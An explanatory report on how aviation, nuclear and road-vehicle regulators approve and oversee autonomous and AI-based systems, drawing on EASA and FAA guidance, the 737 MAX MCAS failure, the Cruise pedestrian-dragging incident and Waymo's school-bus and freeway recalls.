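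Yu and colleagues had four language models review four published assurance cases, three on safety and one on security. They used four review criteria, three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative, improving average scores from 2.65–3.65 to 1.1–2.05 on a scale where 1 is best. One model correctly identified that the case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevented overdoses.

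The models also referred to elements that were not in the cases and missed some duplicated labels. Their quality ratings agreed poorly, scoring between −0.16 and 0.15 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nine of the twelve scores were negative. These scores may exaggerate the disagreement, because most ratings were near the middle of the scale, which can lower the measure. One researcher scored all the reviews, and there was no agreed list of faults to compare them with, so the study cannot show how many real problems the models missed. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

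Language models are probably most useful for suggesting defeaters, because an engineer can reject a silly suggestion in a minute, while a model's false assurance that a case has no gaps could go unnoticed for years. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) aims to automate sorting the good suggestions from the bad as well. That would save time on a long list, but the filter could discard an unusual suggestion, such as a plastic screen across an aisle, before the engineer sees it.

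## Approval before operation in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator has to accept the evidence for a safety-critical system before it enters service. An aviation applicant usually shows compliance using a method the regulator has already accepted. A British nuclear operator, called the licensee because it holds the site licence, instead argues in its own safety case that its chosen methods are good enough.

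The FAA accepts an ASTM specification as a way to comply with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes, as AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports. A manufacturer may propose another method but must then persuade the FAA that it works. Using an accepted method avoids much of that argument. The industry has not finished writing such a method for learned components, so each applicant has to negotiate. The EU's regulator, EASA, says it already applies its draft guidance on AI to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a feature that the existing rules don't cover.

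### EASA's levels of AI and its cap on criticality

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they take from a person. Its concept paper of March 2024 has three levels, each split in two:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person does both; the system improves what the person perceives | It outlines the runway in a camera picture |
| 1B | The person does both; the system helps with the choice | It ranks the airports a pilot could divert to |
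| 2A | The system can act automatically towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | It flies the diversion the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | The system and the person work on a shared goal, and the person can override it | It replans the route with the pilot as the weather changes |
| 3A | The system does both; a person safeguards it | A cargo drone alerts a remote operator when it needs help |
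| 3B | The system does both, unsupervised | A cargo drone has no operator |

At Levels 1 and 2, the person remains accountable for the operation. EASA says Level 3 will need separate thinking about accountability, because authority passes to the machine. In a later summary of the scheme for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for software that analyses information in the background and has no link to decisions.

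The level of AI is separate from the assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1B system does not operate the controls, but it could still lead a crew towards a closed runway. For now, EASA will accept a component trained on labelled examples only if none of its parts needs assurance level A or B, so the highest level allowed is C, which covers "major" failures. For components that learn from unlabelled data, the highest is D. EASA will therefore not yet accept a neural network whose failure could by itself destroy an aircraft, even if a pilot is watching it.

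EASA says it set the cap because it has little operating experience with its own guidance and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. It also says that engineers should not reduce the assurance level of any item inside the unit that contains the learned model. In conventional systems, they can sometimes do this if an independent item protects against the same failure. On a strict reading, an applicant could not bring a level A function under the cap by putting a safety supervisor around a neural network, although ASTM's standard on run-time assurance exists largely to allow such designs. Applicants planning one would benefit from asking EASA before they build it.

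### Learning assurance

Because engineers cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements, EASA proposes learning assurance, which consists of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform well on data it was not trained on, and remain robust. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA, when it proposed the idea, called performing well on new data the main challenge.

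Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down one side and tests going up the other. EASA's process has two Vs, so it looks like a W. For a camera system that locates the runway, the steps would be roughly:

1. Write the requirements, such as the largest permitted error in the aircraft's estimated position, and define the operational design domain.
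2. Collect and label pictures, and keep those for the final test separate from those for training.
3. Train the network and measure its performance on the test pictures.
4. Convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. Test the converted network, because coarser rounding may have changed some of its answers.
6. Install it with the rest of the system and check the original requirements.

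The first V ends with a trained model and the second with a product. If a team skipped step 5, its evidence would be about a network that is never used in flight.

Step 2 is probably the hardest. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the data leave no safety gaps in the operational design domain, and suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking how much data falls in each. If the runway system's domain has eight quantities, including distance, height, sun angle and visibility, and engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 100 million cells, and a million pictures would leave at least 99 per cent of them empty. Halving the width of the bands would multiply the number of cells by 256. Many of the cells describe impossible conditions, such as a low sun at midnight, but somebody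 has to justify each exclusion.

EASA lets the applicant choose the technique. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting many of these objectives. EASA warns that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of them.

### From concept papers to European rules

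A concept paper is not binding. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and cover Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them on 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to specific areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show this phase of the work running until 2027.

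The proposal takes the strictest approach to change after approval. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process, while operators monitor performance in service.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the proposal still goes too far. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Pilots have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they are right that a human override does little good if the pilot cannot tell when to use it. EASA similarly says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. However, a complete ban on automatic action would be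 hard to defend, because aircraft already have conventional systems that act without waiting for the pilot.

EASA released its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. An unsigned summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which engineers wrote every rule and can trace each one. If so, a BDI agent with five hand-written plans might count as conventional software, while the Remote Agent, which composed its own schedules, would come under the AI guidance.

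The same summary describes two ideas that matter for autonomous agents. One is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. This is similar to a safety supervisor, but software that imitates a person may not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. The other is credit for a "net safety benefit". A system that makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA kept its present cap, this credit could allow machine learning in some level B functions. It would also make approval depend on a forecast of lives saved, which the applicant would probably supply.

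### The FAA's roadmap and an unfinished standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles, not objectives for an applicant to meet. One principle is to avoid treating AI as a person. The designer and developer are responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself" (quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). Another is to distinguish learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and may get worse.

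EASA's roadmap forecasts pilot assistance this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA's roadmap gives no dates. This makes it less useful to a company planning a product, although a date 24 years away is also of little use. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA did plan to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early and to be directly involved in AI projects.

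Both regulators have taken part in developing a joint standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. The committee began in 2019. A ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

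The first edition will cover only networks trained on labelled data and then frozen, up to level C. It will not cover information security or human factors. A later edition would have to cover reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. EUROCAE expects the preliminary analysis for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

Even after the standard is published, an air traffic supplier could follow it completely for a frozen network and still have a product that EASA would not accept. Air traffic software has its own scale, on which level 1 is the strictest. The draft standard covers software as strict as level 2, but EASA's 2024 paper excludes both level 1 and level 2.

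### The licensee's own case in nuclear power

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. It sets goals and mostly leaves the methods to the licensee, which must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. That means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR's inspectors compare the licensee's safety case with its Safety Assessment Principles. The principles are guidance for inspectors, so a licensee can depart from one if it can justify the alternative.

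For software in a safety system, ONR looks for two kinds of support. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed suitable standards throughout. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks of the finished product by people who did not develop it. A group of nuclear regulators that includes ONR advises extreme caution about any claim that a single computer-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can still test a claim at that limit on a rig. If the plant needs better protection, the licensee must add a second system of a different kind.

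This gives an applicant with an autonomous agent more freedom than aviation does, because no rule caps machine learning at a particular level. However, the applicant has less certainty, because nobody can say in advance what ONR will accept. ONR commissioned a study of how AI and machine learning fit its principles. Most of the principles are general enough to apply to a neural network as well as to a pump. Production excellence is harder to apply because it assumes recognised standards for the development method, and those for machine learning are still being written. A licensee can try to compensate with more independent testing, but an independent tester also has to decide which pictures represent the store.

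ONR specialists helped write the 2021 white paper that recommends a "governor" between a learned classifier and a robot's motors. The paper is mainly for developers and supplements existing standards for robots and safety-critical software. Its advice fits ONR's approach because a simple governor can have its own standards, tests and independent checks, while the classifier supports a much weaker claim.

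In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency also ran a trial "sandbox", in which specialists discussed how developers might justify two proposed uses of AI. One would inform assessments of a plant's structural condition, and the other would help control a robot arm in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. Discussions like these, held before anyone applies for permission, take little effort and let inspectors learn about the technology without having to make a decision.

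In September 2024, ONR, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* says that the care a system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and advises developers to build on established safety engineering. The paper states that it is not guidance, so a licensee can use it to predict what inspectors will ask but cannot cite it as an accepted way to comply. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI has a scale of autonomy that runs from machines that offer insight to machines that decide with no human intervention. This scale differs from EASA's, so a supplier to both industries has to classify the same product twice.

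Even where approval is required before operation, the regulator doesn't examine every change. A British licensee classifies each modification by its importance to safety. ONR may require its own agreement for the most serious ones, and the licensee's internal process handles the rest. If the worst the waste-store robot could do was scrape a container, ONR might never read its plan library. In the US, an operator may similarly make a change without asking the NRC if its own evaluation finds that the change meets set criteria, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. The operator reports such changes later, at least every two years.

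### What the regulator does not know

The applicant nearly always understands its system better than the regulator does. EASA's conference paper lists questions that an authority could ask, including what expertise, documents and audit access the authority needs and which evidence it can review directly. These questions are sensible, but an authority has to know something about machine learning to judge the answers. The FAA has one chief scientific adviser for the subject, who cannot review every project. The adviser's office states on the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page that traditional aviation design assurance cannot be relied on for machine learning systems.

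The FAA has long dealt with its shortage of staff by delegating some approvals to the manufacturer's employees. These employees know the design, and certification would take far longer without them, but the company whose work they check pays their salaries.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of approval before operation, although the aircraft had conventional automation and no autonomous agent. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. At first, MCAS activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the airflow were high, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees.

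In 2016, after flight tests found handling problems at low speed, Boeing removed the g-force trigger and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A US House of Representatives committee gives both the original and the new limit in its September 2020 final report. The function could now act in ordinary flight, with about four times its original authority, on a reading from one sensor. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

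The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training did not. An international panel of regulators similarly concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments and gone to groups that were not in contact with each other. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, compared with the four seconds or so assumed in official guidance, and had judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

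On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar false reading, killing 157. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down more than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls.

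A change like this would be harder to notice in an agent. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees changed a single number, and any engineer who saw it could have asked for a new hazard analysis. But a retrained network may start to use more of the authority it already has without any number in the specification changing. A regulator can guard against this by fixing the limit on the agent's authority in a separate safety supervisor and requiring the applicant to report every change to that limit. The supervisor's record of interventions would also help, because a sudden rise after an update would mean the agent's behaviour had changed.

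The British approach might not have prevented the accidents. Someone reading a safety case might have noticed that the hazard analysis and the design no longer matched. But the licensee decides how serious each modification is, and an engineer who regarded the new limit as a refinement could have put it in a low category.

Congress tightened delegation in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including changes to it, and gives the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf. There is now some pressure in the other direction. According to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026), a bill on air taxis would make the FAA publish expected timelines for the steps of certification and issue guidance on delegating the work. An amended version passed a Senate committee in July with three votes against. Timelines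 are fair to applicants, but they make it harder for an FAA engineer to stop and ask what a late change does.

Applicants and regulators may also start to use AI to prepare or review the evidence. One finalist in a competition at EASA's conference in September 2026 helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA proposes requiring formal qualification for such a tool if people rely on its output unchecked, but not if someone independently verifies all of it. The rule is sound, but the engineers most likely to want the tool have too little time to check its output.

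### Automatic decisions that regulators have approved

Regulators have approved several systems that make consequential decisions without waiting for a person. All the examples here use conventional software with a narrow task:

| System | What it decides | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on the Piper M600 | Which airport to use, how to get there and how to land | Emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly |
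| Airbus's automatic collision avoidance, which EASA certified in 2009 on the A380 | When to start the climb or descent that the collision-warning system advises | The pilot can disconnect it and fly manually |
| The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that opened in 1995 | When to shut down the reactor | A second protection system without computers backs it up |

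Garmin's system is the closest to an autonomous agent. It compares runways, weather, fuel and terrain, chooses a destination, notifies air traffic control, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop. In December 2025 it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. According to the operator, the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control.

That approval is easier to justify than approval for routine flights would be, because the system normally takes over when nobody on board can fly the aircraft. If it landed safely nine times in ten, it would save most of the people who needed it, but an airliner with the same success rate on scheduled flights would never be certified.

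For learned components, EASA's published examples include a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA describes these as demonstrators to which developers have only partly applied its guidelines.

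## Road vehicles: permits, incident reports and recalls

Road vehicle regulators in the United States examine much less in advance than aviation or nuclear regulators do. Carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags but do not cover how well software drives. States license human drivers, and some also decide which companies may run driverless cars. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts mainly once cars are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

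California has one of the stricter permit systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing without a human driver and another for regular service, and the state's Public Utilities Commission issues a separate permit for carrying passengers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a fleet's operation, such as freeway driving, and let police cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas law, by contrast, bars cities from regulating automated vehicles.

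### Crash reports and recalls

NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Reportable crashes include those in which someone died or went to hospital and the automated system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash (Mondaq, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*). In one reported crash, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. It told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

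The order covers crashes, so a car can break a traffic law repeatedly without producing a single report under it.

A recall starts when a manufacturer decides, on its own or under pressure from NHTSA, that its product has a safety defect. The manufacturer must then describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, which publishes the report. A robotaxi company usually owns all the affected cars and can update them remotely, so it may finish the repair before it files the recall. In that case the recall mainly puts the fault on public record and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

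### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath, according to Luu, who cites the investigation report that Cruise and GM commissioned.

The software moved the car because it had misjudged the collision. Cruise says it classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* quotes findings by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which concluded that this mistake led the car to pull over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

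Pulling over is a sensible response to a side scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The software misclassified the collision as a side scrape and chose a reasonable action for that type, so a proof about its decisions alone would not have protected the woman. A safer rule would keep the car where it was after any contact that might involve a person, whatever the type of collision, until a human had checked. That rule would sometimes block a street unnecessarily. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after more kinds of collision.

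Regulators did not get a full account at first. Cruise tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Cruise's staff relied on the video and did not explain what it showed. In its suspension order, the DMV said that the footage it first saw ended when the car stopped after the impact, and that it learned about the second movement from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

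For the commissioned report, the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Its criticisms included poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude to regulators (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). The firm found no intentional deception, according to the title of SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024).

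The later penalties suggest that finding was too favorable to Cruise. The Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for Cruise's owner, GM. Losing the permits and the public's trust probably cost far more, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

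Post-market regulation depends heavily on what the company discloses, because the company holds the recordings and knows which parts matter. In this case, a hit-and-run driver had caused the first impact, so a report that ended when the Cruise car first stopped would have looked complete.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In August 2025, Waymo produced a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says the new predictions interacted with an existing feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. As a result, the software could classify a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car could drive past while the lights were still flashing.

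Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus, on 22 September. NHTSA learned from a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on the same date, near children getting off, and opened an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the investigators noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, eventually documented 19 such incidents.

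Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software in every car so that moving out of a school bus's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for it. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). NHTSA followed with a formal request for information on 3 December. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its update had already made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars.

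The violations continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Excluding the holidays, the five since November average about one a week, compared with the 1.5 a week the district had complained of earlier. With counts this small, the difference could easily be chance.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes the case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the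 car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

Here the software stopped and requested human input when it was uncertain, as designers usually recommend. But the person gave a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The November update could not have prevented this, because it corrected the priority between two rules. One possible protection is to require a second source, such as the car's own cameras, to confirm that the bus's lights are off before the car moves again after stopping for a bus, though the car would then sometimes wait longer than necessary.

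In November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA began checking whether it had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and incidents then had nearly a year to accumulate, so the higher count afterwards does not show that the update made matters worse. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

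### Closed lanes on the freeway

A second series of failures led California to restrict the conditions in which Waymo's cars may operate. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the school bus failures, the software had also put a useful rule ahead of a more important one.

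Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled all 3,871 of its cars. NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim measure while the company worked on the software. The cars returned to freeways that summer with an update. In November, three of them entered an active construction zone on US Highway 101. Another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris, until officers blocked it.

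On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work for construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in other states too. On 19 November, it filed another recall for closed lanes, with the remedy still in development. Waymo said that none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or injury. On the same day, it filed a separate recall for junctions where an officer directs traffic. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed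 freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

The freeway order in effect requires advance approval for one part of the operational design domain. Waymo has to supply evidence before its cars can return to freeways, but its service continues on ordinary streets. The published accounts of the order do not give a pass mark. If the DMV wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed zones it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. It can collect some of these encounters because it may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

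Narrowing the operating conditions does not always work quickly. A limit on heavy rain, for example, protects a car only if the company can predict which streets will flood. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, after its cars drove into standing water. Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

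### UN type approval and the British Act

Under type approval, a regulator must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The manufacturer submits the type to a national authority, which examines and tests it and issues a certificate that other participating countries accept. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must present a safety case and operate a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks. The evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service.

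The forum adopted two parallel texts. One, numbered 185 in the GlobalAutoRegs (2026) copy, is a regulation for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation that suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect in such a country only if that country writes it into national law. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in November 2026, because a new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the forum adopts it.

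Great Britain is setting up its own system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in which the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves and a named company will be answerable for how each one drives. The Act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commission's consultation had found no majority on how safe they should be. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes ten draft principles for applying the Act's standard. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, which would closely fit the Cruise case.

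Only part of this system is in operation. The rules on permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026 so that pilot services could start early, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the full Act to take effect from late 2027.

| System | Before the public uses the vehicle | Afterwards | Status in November 2026 |
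|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker certifies the vehicle; some states require permits for driverless operation | Crash reports, investigations, recalls, limits on permits | In use |
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority examines the safety case, safety management and tests | The maker monitors vehicles and reports events | Adopted, not yet in force |
| Great Britain | The government authorises the vehicle; passenger services need permits | Monitoring, penalties, independent incident inspectors | Permits available; authorisation still to come |

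### What each approach learns, and at what cost

Advance approval might not have caught the school-bus fault. An examiner with a list of road situations would probably have included a stopped school bus, but Waymo's software from before August 2025 might well have passed. The fault appeared when a later release changed the software's predictions. To catch it before it reached the public, a regulator would have had to repeat the test on that release or require Waymo to do so under a change plan approved in advance.

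Under regulation after deployment, the fault came to light within weeks because the fleet drove so far. From mid-September until the update began on 5 November, Waymo's cars covered roughly 15 million miles with the faulty software. No developer could have driven that distance on a test track, and a simulator would have shown the fault only if somebody had included a school bus that behaved realistically. Waymo finished installing the fix in every car 18 days after deciding on it. A long official review of each update might have kept the faulty release off the road, but it would also have delayed the correction of any fault that got through.

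Members of the public bear the risk while a company gathers this evidence. In one Austin case, a car passed a school bus while a pupil was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the school district said it could not let Waymo endanger pupils "while it attempts to implement a fix". Texas cities cannot regulate these cars, so the district could only ask for a pause. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also omits that all 3,067 cars had the same fault at once, whereas only some human drivers pass school buses.

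Supporters of the American approach reply that delay causes injuries too. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and injures people at half the average human rate of about 77 per 100 million miles. If a nine-month review kept it off the road, human drivers would cover those 78 million miles instead and cause about 30 more injuries. Waymo claims a reduction of more than half, so on its own figures the same delay would cause even more injuries. When NHTSA streamlined crash reporting in 2025, its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said companies could now "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). The calculation works only if the fleet is already safer than human drivers, and a new company cannot show that until it has driven many miles.

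Advocates of common rules want a minimum standard before automated driving starts. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN regulations for this reason. But in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, calls them the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. Carmakers also welcome the regulations because one approval can let them sell in many markets.

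The two approaches increasingly overlap, because the UN rules require monitoring in service and California now demands evidence before Waymo's cars return to freeways. Both still depend on someone noticing failures that cause no crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential, but a rule limited to crashes would not have covered any of the 24 Austin violations. Requiring companies to report every time a car passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane would take little extra work, since Waymo's engineers already look for such events. The regulator could then compare the rates before and after each update without relying on a school district to count violations.
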